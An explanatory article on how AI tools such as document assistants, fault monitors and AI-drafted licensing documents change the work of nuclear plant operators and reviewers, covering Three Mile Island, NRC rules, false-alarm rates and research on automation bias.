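# AI and the human operator in nuclear power and other high-hazard industries: how the job changes, and how fast to let it change

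## What operators do and why they are there

Nuclear power stations, chemical works and airliners are called high-hazard systems because a serious failure can kill people who had no part in running them. Each has an operator, who runs or supervises the process from a control room or cockpit and is responsible for it. Machines have done much of the moment-to-moment work for decades. These industries are now also adopting artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Some AI systems only search documents or monitor equipment for faults, while others run part of the process.

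How AI changes an operator's job depends on what the operator did before. This is unusually easy to find out for nuclear power, because American regulations describe the operator's work in detail.

### A shift in the control room

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Water carries the heat out of the core, the part that holds the fuel, and the heat makes steam to drive a turbine. The crew has to hold the chain reaction at the intended rate and keep the core under water. The core has to stay under water even after shutdown, when the chain reaction has stopped, because radioactive material in the fuel still gives off heat.

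The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists five posts on a shift crew. A shift manager has overall charge, and a unit supervisor directs the work on one reactor. Unit operators work at the panels, a shift technical advisor gives engineering advice, and non-licensed operators work out in the plant. In *questions about civ nuke power*, a thread on a forum for nuclear workers, a user called M1Ark described a day out in the plant. The outgoing shift hands over at 6.15, and the whole crew meets half an hour later. The operator then spends two or three hours walking an area such as the turbine building with a radio, taking readings on a handheld computer, topping up and draining fluids, reporting worn equipment and responding to alarms that have come up in the control room. This is only one anonymous account, but it gives an idea of how much a crew learns about its plant from people walking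 round it.

In the control room, operators spend most of the shift monitoring meters, displays and annunciators (alarms that light up and sound when a reading leaves its normal range). They also keep logs. My Next Move's *Nuclear Power Reactor Operators*, an American careers guide, describes the manual part of the job: operators move the control rods (which absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction), start and stop equipment, and adjust coolant temperature and power, "following standard procedures".

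Plants have written procedures for normal running, abnormal conditions and emergencies, and these fix most of the steps in advance. The one decision left to the crew is which procedure applies, and to make it they must recognise what state the plant is in. The examination for senior operators tests this skill.

eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, the licensing rule in the US government's online code of regulations, defines a reactor's "controls" narrowly, as the apparatus that directly affects its power level or its reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away). Only a licensed operator may work them, or a trainee whom a licensed operator is directing on the spot. A senior operator's licence adds the authority to direct other licensed people. Candidates sit a written paper that draws on 14 topics, from reactor theory to the ways in which safety systems fail.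 They also take an operating test, usually on a simulator that copies their own plant's control room, and before they apply they must have made at least five significant changes to reactivity or power, on the plant or the simulator. The licence is good for one facility and runs for six years. To keep it active the holder must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and anyone who falls short must first put in 40 hours under supervision. A further operating test comes round every year.

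A licensed operator must also be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) lists as a violation a lapse of only 5 to 10 seconds at the H. B. Robinson plant in April 1994, when every licensed operator had left the area around the controls. The details of the rule may soon change, because an executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months.

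### The machinery that acts without them

In the first seconds of an accident, the main safeguard is usually automatic equipment rather than the crew. Every reactor has an independent protection system that shuts the plant down when a reading passes a set limit, whoever or whatever is in control at the time. Other equipment starts emergency cooling in the same way. The plant also has physical barriers: the metal tubes that seal in the fuel, the steel vessel and pipework that hold the cooling water, and a gas-tight containment building around everything. Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It uses several independent barriers so that no single failure leads to an accident.

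Because so much equipment runs automatically, a large part of the operator's work is supervisory control, which means setting goals, watching a machine do the task and stepping in when needed. The operator is in effect another layer of defence, and a useful one, because a person can sometimes work out the cause of a failure that the designers did not foresee. But operators can also switch off other layers of defence, as the crew at Three Mile Island did in 1979.

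### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. These pumps supplied water to the steam generators, which removed heat from the reactor's cooling water. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out.

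The control panel had an indicator light for this valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut, and the leak went on for more than two hours.

Emergency cooling had meanwhile started automatically, and the operators cut it from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The plant had no instrument for the water level in the reactor vessel because the vessel was always full in normal running. The crew therefore judged by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the circuit's pressure, and assumed that if the tank had enough water, so did the core. That assumption was false with the relief valve at the top of the tank stuck open. The level in the tank was high, and the operators reduced the flow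 because they habitually held the level at a specified mark and never let the system fill completely. They also turned off the reactor coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water in the vessel dropped, much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the Commission estimated that the metal tubes had failed on around 90 per cent of the fuel rods.

The control room made all this harder to see. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The alarm printer ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Many alarms were lit even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit.

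Defence in depth kept the effects outside the plant very small. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped over the following month, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling circuit. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called the operators' actions the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident, but it also found faults in training, procedures and control-room design. In September 1977 a relief valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because they too were relying on the pressurizer level. They were luckier, since the reactor was at only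 9 per cent power and the crew closed a second valve on the same line after about 20 minutes. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned in a memorandum that at full power the core might well have lost its water. Both the company and the NRC investigated, yet neither told other plants what their operators ought to do. Given all this, the Commission judged that such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

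One finding supports taking people out of the loop, but the story also shows why they are needed. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had left the emergency cooling alone. The automatic equipment did not stop the leak, however. That took someone who understood that there was a leak, and at Davis-Besse someone recognized it within 20 minutes.

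The reforms strengthened both automatic protection and the operators' ability to run the plant. The NRC's list includes stronger requirements for automatic shutdown, an overhaul of operator training and staffing, and better instruments and controls. Human factors engineering, the design and testing of equipment, procedures and staffing around what people can reliably do, also underwent sweeping change. The industry set up its own policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and plant owners began programmes to collect and share operating experience, a process that had failed after Davis-Besse.

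### Automation, autonomy and learned behaviour

By 1979, reactors were already heavily automated. At Three Mile Island, equipment shut down the turbine and the reactor, opened a relief valve and started emergency cooling before anyone in the control room understood the situation. This was automation, meaning that the equipment followed rules engineers had set in advance. Autonomy is a system's ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed it to handle. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes this distinction and uses the reactor protection system as its example of automation. A plant can be heavily automated and have no autonomy. The equipment at Three Mile Island, for example, had no means of determining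 that a valve had stuck.

AI is also distinct from autonomy. A program that finds the right page in a manual may use AI but have no autonomy over the plant, and engineers may be able to build an autonomous system without AI.

Machine learning changes where a system's behaviour comes from. In a conventional protection system, an engineer writes the rule, for instance that the reactor shuts down if pressure exceeds a certain value. An operator can learn that rule, look at the gauge and tell whether the system should have acted. The developers of a machine-learning system instead supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal values until its outputs match the examples well enough. Nobody writes the rule, and often nobody can work it out from the trained system. The three regulators draw the same contrast, noting that reactor operators can memorise their logic circuits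 and readily notice when one misbehaves, while many AI systems give the user little information about how they got from input to output.

The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the crew because it showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. One sentence of training would have corrected the misunderstanding, but a learned system's errors may not follow a rule that simple. An operator might know from experience that the system is usually correct and still be unable to tell when it is about to be wrong. If the plant owner (the company that holds the licence) later retrains the system on new data, even that experience may stop being a good guide.

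Few operators could explain how every instrument they rely on works. They trust their meters largely because the meters are predictable and a second instrument can usually confirm the first. An opaque component may be acceptable on similar terms, if the operator has an independent way to check it and enough time to do so. Whether it meets those terms has to be judged for each use.

### Showing that a system is safe enough

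Safety assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for its use. The result is often a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a plant or system is acceptably safe. The plant owner must show the regulator that the risks are under control. Operators go through a comparable process. Their examinations, simulator tests and minimum hours on shift are evidence that a particular person can be trusted with a particular reactor.

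The value of this sort of evidence depends on which accidents it considers. Before 1979 the NRC's licensing reviews concentrated on large breaks in the cooling circuit, although a major government study had shown in 1974 that small breaks were much more likely and could do the same damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island noted that, on that study's figures, an accident of this kind was to be expected in the 400 reactor-years that American plants had by then run. The firm that designed the plant had never systematically examined how well its control room would work in a serious accident. It is even easier to concentrate on the wrong accidents when reviewing learned software, because its developers cannot list its possible failures by reading through its rules.

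Two questions follow for nuclear power and for the other high-hazard industries. How does AI change what operators do? And should companies deploy it slowly enough for safety assurance to keep up? General answers are not worth much without cases, and cases are hard to compare unless one asks the same things of each:

- What did the operator do before the system arrived, and what does the operator do after?
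- Can a person still intervene in time?
- What evidence did the regulator or the plant owner demand?
- How long did it take to get from proposal to use?

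## AI assistants and fault monitors in today's nuclear plants

Most of the AI in American nuclear plants in 2026 works on documents. According to a summary in ITHome's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in October that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had the chance to adopt AI tools that year and that most did. That presumably includes plants where engineers can only ask a search tool questions, so it shows how widely the software has spread but very little about how much anyone relies on it. A smaller group of tools monitors sensor data for signs of failing equipment.

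### Searching and sorting the records

Nuclear plants produce a lot of paperwork, because staff have to document that the plant complies with its licence and record what they did about every problem. Many of the people who know how to find things in the archive are retiring. The founders of Nuclearn, which sells AI to nuclear plants, attribute the demand for its products to "not enough people and too much work", according to Barrick in *With a Workforce Crisis on the Horizon*. Barrick writes for SJF Ventures, which has invested in Nuclearn.

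The tool with the widest reach is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Its developer, the Californian company Atomic Canyon (2026), announced in August that NIVA was available across the North American fleet to plants that are members of the three organisations behind the project. These are the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (the industry's self-policing body), EPRI (a research organisation) and the Nuclear Energy Institute (a trade association).

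A user types a question in ordinary language. Search software finds relevant passages, and a language model (a program trained to write using large amounts of text) uses them to write an answer that cites the source records. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Atomic Canyon trained its own models for this on 53 million pages of nuclear documents, according to Nuclear Engineering International. NIVA's Knowledge Assistant draws on regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. NIVA's Operating Experience Assistant searches accounts of earlier events at other plants by meaning as well as by keyword.

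Citations let the user check what an answer contains but not what the search missed, and for operating experience, missing something relevant is the more worrying error. A good search tool might have led the crew at Three Mile Island to the stuck-valve incident at Davis-Besse, but only if somebody had already recorded the lesson for other plants.

NIVA went from proposal to use in about a year. The three industry bodies chose Atomic Canyon through a competition that opened in 2025, the company's founder told Axios (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026). *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides for an NRC symposium, says that requirements were gathered and a first version of the portal was produced in the third quarter of 2025. Both assistants were ready for the pilot by early 2026. A troubleshooting module, which would help staff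 plan what to do about degraded equipment, was due in the second quarter but was still in development in August, with a pilot planned for later in the year. The delay is not a bad sign, because this module is the part of NIVA closest to an operator's decisions.

There is little evidence to report. A committee from the industry bodies and five plant owners oversaw the pilot, which lasted about six months. Austin's slides contain no accuracy figures and label all their screenshots as unverified output. Atomic Canyon says users have begun to see benefits, but this is a company's claim about its own product.

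Other tools sort condition reports, which plant staff write whenever they find something wrong, from a broken office chair to a broken pipe. Experienced staff spend tens of hours reviewing them, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, built a tool called MIRACLE to do some of this work, and Nuclearn sells another. The dangerous mistake is to file a report as trivial because it sounds unremarkable. A slightly warm pipe downstream of a relief valve, for example, may mean nothing, or it may mean that the valve is leaking. Most reports are easy to classify, so a tool's average accuracy would be a poor measure of how often it makes this mistake.

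In July, Nuclearn launched a more ambitious product, Equipment AI, which combines sensor histories with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff decide whether an alarm matters (Nuclearn, 2026). The company says the product is in use at several plants and has greatly sped up diagnosis, but gives no measurements. Accounts of its customer base also differ. *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI* reports that the company's tools are in more than 65 reactors worldwide, while ITHome's summary reports more than 65 American partners.

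Some plant owners have adopted AI assistants on their own. Diablo Canyon in California was the first American nuclear plant to use generative AI (AI that produces text or other content), according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. Its owner hoped to cut document searches from hours to seconds. Southern Nuclear employees have built their own assistants with Microsoft's Copilot. Nuclear News' *Power & Operations* reports thousands of documented uses in maintenance, operations and safety across the company's plants.

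The operator's job has changed only modestly so far. Operators with a question about an odd reading used to search the archive or ask a colleague who had seen it before. Now they can also ask an AI assistant, but they then have to judge whether its answer is right. They usually have plenty of time to do this, because literature searches aren't needed in the first minute of an accident.

### Which changes need the regulator's approval

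These tools take in records and sensor data and produce text, which a person may or may not act on. None of them operates the plant's controls. According to ITHome's summary, Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, told IEEE Spectrum that nobody wants a machine to make decisions that could affect operations, and that people will be involved in running plants for a very long time.

The distinction matters legally. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.59, determines when the owner of a licensed reactor can change the plant or its procedures without asking first. If a change alters the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence, the NRC has to approve it. Otherwise the owner compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report and applies eight criteria. The owner needs a licence amendment if, for example, the change would

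- make an accident, or a malfunction of equipment important to safety, more than minimally more likely;
- create the possibility of an accident of a type that the report does not cover;
- allow such equipment to malfunction with a result that the report does not cover; or
- replace a method of analysis on which the report depends.

The owner makes this assessment itself and keeps a written record for the NRC to inspect.

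A document assistant will normally pass easily, because it changes neither the plant nor the procedures that the report describes. An AI system that adjusted the flow of feedwater would not pass so easily, because a software error could cause a malfunction that nobody had analysed. Whether a fault monitor needs approval depends on how it is used. One that only adds a warning doesn't need it. But if the owner wants to rely on the monitor to test a pump less often, and the technical specifications fix the interval between tests, the NRC has to agree.

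The regulator may therefore never examine the evidence for the tools that are spreading fastest. This is defensible, since plants do not seek approval for a new filing system either, and the operator must still follow written procedures whatever a chatbot suggests. But the rule covers how a change affects the plant and its safety analysis, so a tool that gradually changes what engineers read before they decide can affect safety without meeting any of the eight criteria.

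### Software that looks for faults

A conventional alarm sounds when a reading passes a fixed limit. A fault monitor instead estimates what the reading should be, given what else is happening in the plant, and warns when the actual reading differs. It can therefore detect a slow drift while the reading is still well within its limits.

Argonne National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, has developed a monitor called PRO-AID (Parameter-Free Reasoning Operator for Automated Identification and Diagnosis). It uses physical principles as well as data to find faults such as biased sensors and cooling failures, according to the laboratory's *Argonne Helps Nuclear Industry Embrace AI to Speed Up Licensing*.

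A heat exchanger shows why the physics is useful. Hot water on one side gives up heat to cold water on the other, and apart from small losses the two amounts must match. If the temperature and flow readings imply that the hot side is losing more heat than the cold side is gaining, either a sensor is wrong or heat is going somewhere it should not. If one of the thermometers is also used in a second calculation, for the next stretch of pipe, and that one fails to balance too, the thermometer is the most likely cause. If the second calculation balances, the fault is probably elsewhere. A crew can follow this reasoning and check it with a calculator, which they can't do with many learned models.

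PRO-AID uses automated reasoning to work through such questions as an operator might, and a language model to explain the result to staff. Argonne has tested it on its Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, an experimental facility. But no commercial nuclear plant was using it in April 2025, according to Richard Vilim, a senior engineer at Argonne, in Mint's *Nuclear power is back*. One reason was that the owner of an old plant cannot always be sure new monitoring is worth the cost.

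Some monitors are further along. Verdantix's *Nuclear’s comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI*, a consultancy report, says that AI at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania flagged badly calibrated sensors before they caused expensive reductions in power, and that the plant's owner, Constellation, was extending the system to its other plants. Russia's state company Rosatom has begun trial operation of a fault-prediction system at its Novovoronezh, Leningrad and Beloyarsk plants. Kommersant's *Российская система на базе платформы «АтомМайнд» запущена на Нововоронежской АЭС* reports that specialists still make the decisions, and that the trial will determine whether the system is ready for permanent use. The trial is a hold point, a stage that a system may not pass until someone has accepted the evidence, but Kommersant does not say how well the system must perform to pass.

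A fault monitor could change the operator's job more than a document assistant does. Vilim told Mint that if a machine takes over some of the lower-level work, "you don't need to replace" a person who retires. He also expects plant owners to put monitoring staff from several plants in one place, as gas-powered plants already do. But the people who walk round a plant taking readings also check in person whether a warning is real, so the number a plant needs depends partly on how often the warnings are wrong.

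### Why most warnings may be false

Because real faults are rare, most of the alarms from even a very good monitor can be false. In an illustrative case, with numbers not taken from any plant, a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The monitor detects 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of checks where nothing is wrong.

In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, and the monitor will catch 99 of them. The other 99,900 checks will produce 999 false alarms. Staff therefore receive 1,098 warnings, of which 99 are real, or about 9 per cent. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

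P(fault given a warning) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

At 1,000 checks a day, the staff would get about 11 warnings, of which on average one would be real. If each took an hour to investigate, they would fill more than a working day for one person. Nuclearn's marketing describes telling nuisance alarms from real ones as "a full-time job", which seems about right. After a few months, anyone would start to expect the next warning to be false, and they would usually be correct. The crew at Three Mile Island had grown used to lit alarms in much the same way.

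The share of warnings that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. If the false alarm rate were cut to 0.1 per cent, about half the warnings would be real. Without that cut, even a monitor that caught every fault would be right in only 9 per cent of its warnings.

Another solution is to require a second check. If a separate method with the same error rates examined all 1,098 warnings, it would confirm about 98 of the real ones and only 10 of the false ones, so 91 per cent of the confirmed warnings would be genuine. It would also miss one more fault. This works only if the two methods make their mistakes independently. Two models that learned from the same sensor records may well make the same mistakes, which is a good reason to pair a learned model with a calculation from physics, or with a person who goes to look at the pump.

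Silence from the monitor is much more informative. On these figures, a fault is present in only about 1 of every 99,000 checks that produce no warning. Staff could reasonably take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, as long as the 99 per cent detection rate holds for the fault in question. Nobody knows the rate for a kind of fault that was absent from the training data, and staff cannot tell from the silence whether they are facing one.

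These monitors give notice before a reading reaches its limit, so there is normally time for a person to intervene. The protection system also remains in place whether or not anyone believes the warning. However, the operator may no longer be inclined to use the time to intervene.

### RegLab and its mock safety case

Regulators have been working out what evidence they would want for such a monitor. The Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of the OECD group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a regulatory sandbox called RegLab, in which regulators and companies discuss a hypothetical system without any licence depending on the outcome. About 30 people from seven countries met in Toronto in October 2025, according to the agency's *AI in nuclear operations*.

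Their imaginary system used AI to monitor real-time data from many sensors and identify behaviour that operators would not expect. The plant owner hoped to detect faults early, manage changing risks, schedule maintenance according to risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. Participants wrote a mock safety case for the system and examined it over two workshops. The safety case also covered security, safeguards against the misuse of nuclear material, and environmental protection.

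The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* records that the participants wanted AI systems to show their working, with numbers, in a form that an auditor could check. But they concluded that explanation alone would not be enough where the safety consequences were serious. This seems right, because an explanation can show the crew that a warning came from two temperature readings, but not that the thermometers are sound or that the model would have noticed a different fault.

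The participants were also concerned about data. A plant collects huge quantities of it, but almost all of it comes from normal operation, and the monitor has to recognise faults. They asked for representative, well-managed data, independent verification, and tight limits to stop anyone using the system outside the conditions it was trained on, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

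Running closer to the limits, as proposed, would make an AI monitor's failure more serious. Plants keep a margin between normal conditions and the point where damage could begin, partly because nobody knows the plant's exact state. An owner might argue that an AI monitor reduces this uncertainty, so the plant can safely use some of the margin. If a monitor that only adds warnings fails, the plant is no worse off than before it was installed, but if the owner has given up margin because of the monitor, its failure leaves the plant less safe than before.

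The RegLab participants responded by insisting on diverse and redundant barriers. They suggested that fixed rules or physics models should corroborate the AI's output, or that the AI should only supplement a conventional analysis. Both are versions of the independent second check, but neither establishes how much margin an owner could give up, partly because there is no accepted way to estimate a learned system's probability of failure.

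Nuclear News also reports worries about operators losing skills and about legal responsibility. The plant owner now has the duty to act on warnings, but it may become less clear who should have acted if a regulator can also see plant data in real time.

RegLab tested no real software, so it cannot show whether any monitor works, but it gives some idea of the pace of safety assurance. An earlier British exercise, which also used mock safety cases, recommended phasing in AI to build confidence and experience (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published*, 2023). In 2026, RegLab's main recommendation was to set up working groups to develop guidance on good practice, including standards for verifying AI. NIVA went from requirements to use across the whole fleet in less time than passed between those two recommendations.

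### Is paperwork safety work?

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that document assistants can do harm in licensing even though they only deal with paper. Their report, *Fission for Algorithms*, was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, but both support nuclear energy. Guerra, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, argues that nuclear power is safe "because we make it safe", through the time that people spend on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong.

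The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit all use of generative AI in nuclear permitting. The reasoning is that part of a safety document's value comes from the work of preparing it. An engineer who has to describe how a cooling system could fail must first investigate the system, and may discover an inconsistency between two drawings along the way. If a machine writes the description, the document may look the same even though nobody has done that investigation. The institute adds that language models often make mistakes and that even minute errors can have catastrophic results.

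The Department of Energy (2026) announced that in a March 2026 demonstration, an AI tool called Gordian, from the company Everstar, produced a 208-page licensing document in one day. A team would typically need four to six weeks. *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that the United States has set a maximum of 18 months for licensing commercial reactor designs, which creates pressure to save time on such documents.

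Gordian's output was only one chapter of a licence application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), although FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* called it a licence application. The chapter described a generic reactor design that nobody had applied to build. Engineers had already written a preliminary safety analysis in the format the Department of Energy uses for experimental reactors, and Gordian converted it into the format the NRC uses for commercial ones.

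This weakens the objection in one respect, because converting an existing analysis from one format to another is about as close to pure paperwork as licensing gets. But a team that spends a month reformatting a safety analysis has to read all of it, and some gaps are found only that way. The Department says that Gordian also identified missing information. One expert then checked the output for accuracy and consistency and found it of good quality. The Department does not report how long the expert took or how many errors the draft contained, and a scoring scheme for the tool was still in development. The demonstration therefore shows that the software is fast, but not whether anything was lost.

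Idaho National Laboratory produced better evidence about errors when it tested a different tool on the same generic reactor. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of a pre-release Microsoft product to draft one chapter of a safety analysis from design documents. The design limited the containment building's leak rate to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at a stated pressure, but the draft gave the limit as 10,500. Specialists who reviewed the chapter also found that it included an emergency core cooling system and boric acid control, neither of which the design relied on, and that it gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the facility can take no more than 20. The text also contained fragments of conversation between the tool's software agents.

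The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and its document-checking feature was not working. When the team gave one section to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both reported the leak limit correctly. Errors that better software no longer makes are a poor basis for the case against AI drafting.

The reviewers still estimated that the poor draft would save about half the time of writing the chapter by hand, though nobody timed them. The National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC), which sponsored the work, had suggested a saving of up to 50 per cent in a white paper written before there was a draft to review.

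### Whether expert review survives

Supporters of these tools reply to the AI Now Institute that experts check everything. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, says in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI gets the work perhaps 70 to 90 per cent of the way, and that the expert must examine the output and is responsible for it. The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) that people do the final validation and that AI helps them find gaps in the safety analysis. An NRC official quoted by FedScoop said much the same about his agency's use of AI.

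I think the promise is sincere, but people may not be able to keep it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, either by missing what the machine does not flag or by following it when it is wrong. Stein (2026) applies this to nuclear document review in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, where he asks, "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, raises this concern even though he wants the industry to adopt AI.

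He concedes that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulation and takes most of his numbers from medicine. In a large randomised study, clinicians diagnosed written cases with and without help from AI. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while AI that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its answers, the drop was 9.1 points, but this improvement was not statistically significant. This fits RegLab's conclusion about explanation. In other medical studies, clinicians who had the right answer changed it to a wrong one after consulting a computer in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

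Unlike the work in these studies, nuclear review takes months, and several people look at the same document and have to give written reasons, which should help. Stein accepts this but thinks that slow work has its own hazards. Reviewers get used to a tool that is nearly always right and stop practising the skills they would need to catch its errors, and each may assume that a colleague has checked. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag.

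Better software could therefore make review worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crude tool leaves 20 errors in a draft. Its reviewers know it is unreliable and catch 90 per cent of them, so two remain. A much better tool leaves four errors, but its reviewers have grown used to clean drafts and catch half, so two still remain, and these are likely to be the subtle ones. Nobody knows whether nuclear reviewers' performance would decline this much, but a plant owner cannot rule it out by citing the software's accuracy.

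Where a conclusion matters to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified person form an initial view before seeing the AI's output. This uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save, so Stein would reserve it for the findings with the most serious consequences. Stein also recommends that staff do some reviews without AI to keep the skill, and that a named individual answer for each judgement. Organisations should also occasionally insert deliberate errors into documents and count how many the reviewers find.

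The seeded errors would be an easy way to settle part of the argument. Somebody could put 20 wrong numbers into Gordian's 208 pages, including a doubled leak limit, and give the document to experts who had been using the tool for a year. The Department of Energy has instead announced plans to add an AI agent that will check the AI's drafts against NRC guidance before anyone submits them. That may well remove errors, but two language models may not be independent checks on each other, and the human expert would then be reading a draft that a machine had already approved.

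## What experiments show about people who supervise automation

An engineer reviewing an AI-drafted document can come back to it the next day, but an operator supervising an automatic system may have only minutes to notice that it has gone wrong, work out what the plant is doing and take over. Psychologists have studied people in this position for decades. Most of the automation in their experiments followed fixed rules, but the results are relevant to AI too, because much of the difficulty comes from the operator's role rather than the type of software.

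### Why taking over is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that operators may matter more as control systems become more advanced, while their daily work prepares them less and less for the moments when they matter. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, writing mainly about process plants. Her argument has five premises:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator gets the remaining tasks, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
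2. People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens.
3. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice.
4. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant, which people build up by controlling it.
5. An automatic system usually needs help because something is wrong with the process, so the operator who steps in needs more skill than usual and less to do.

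If all five hold, automation leaves people with a job that only someone already controlling the plant could do well.

Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 support the second premise. Even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can alert them to a change, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants make operators keep a log so that they have to look at the readings. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, which is slightly worrying because reactor crews keep many logs.

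Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If engineers installed the computer because it weighs more information than a person and acts faster, nobody can check its work as it goes along, and the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That judgement may be unreliable, since the plant might not have needed the computer if human judgement had been good enough for the decision.

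Bainbridge drew on studies of process operators who had to move a plant from one steady level of output to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and brought the output smoothly to the new level, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. She argued that an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may in effect become inexperienced again. If the plant responds oddly when they take over, they can't easily tell whether it is faulty or they have misjudged the controls. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, and it is hard to learn from classroom teaching alone. The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, but their successors will not have.

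The fourth premise is about knowing the current state of the plant. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Reactor crews still hand over and meet at the start of a shift. An operator who suddenly has to replace an automatic system doesn't get that time to prepare.

Bainbridge reported mixed early evidence. In one study, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. So automation can improve a person's grasp of a situation if it removes work that was interfering with it.

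Nuclear plants already use some of the remedies she proposed. She thought only reliable automatic equipment could handle failures that develop within seconds, and gave the pressurised water reactor (the type at Three Mile Island) as an example. Protection systems do this job, so her argument applies mainly to the period afterwards, when the crew has to work out what has happened. She also wanted operators to practise on simulators or control the plant by hand briefly in every shift. The yearly operating test gives American reactor operators some of this practice. But the rule on keeping a licence active is based on the number of shifts worked, so a quarter spent mostly watching seems to count as much as one spent making adjustments.

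Instructors also can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, however good the simulator is, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem.

### Higher automation and harder falls

Bainbridge's argument predicts that as a machine takes over more of a task, the work should go better while the machine functions and worse when it stops. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 paper by Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, defended the idea. Three of the four had tested it with another colleague in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

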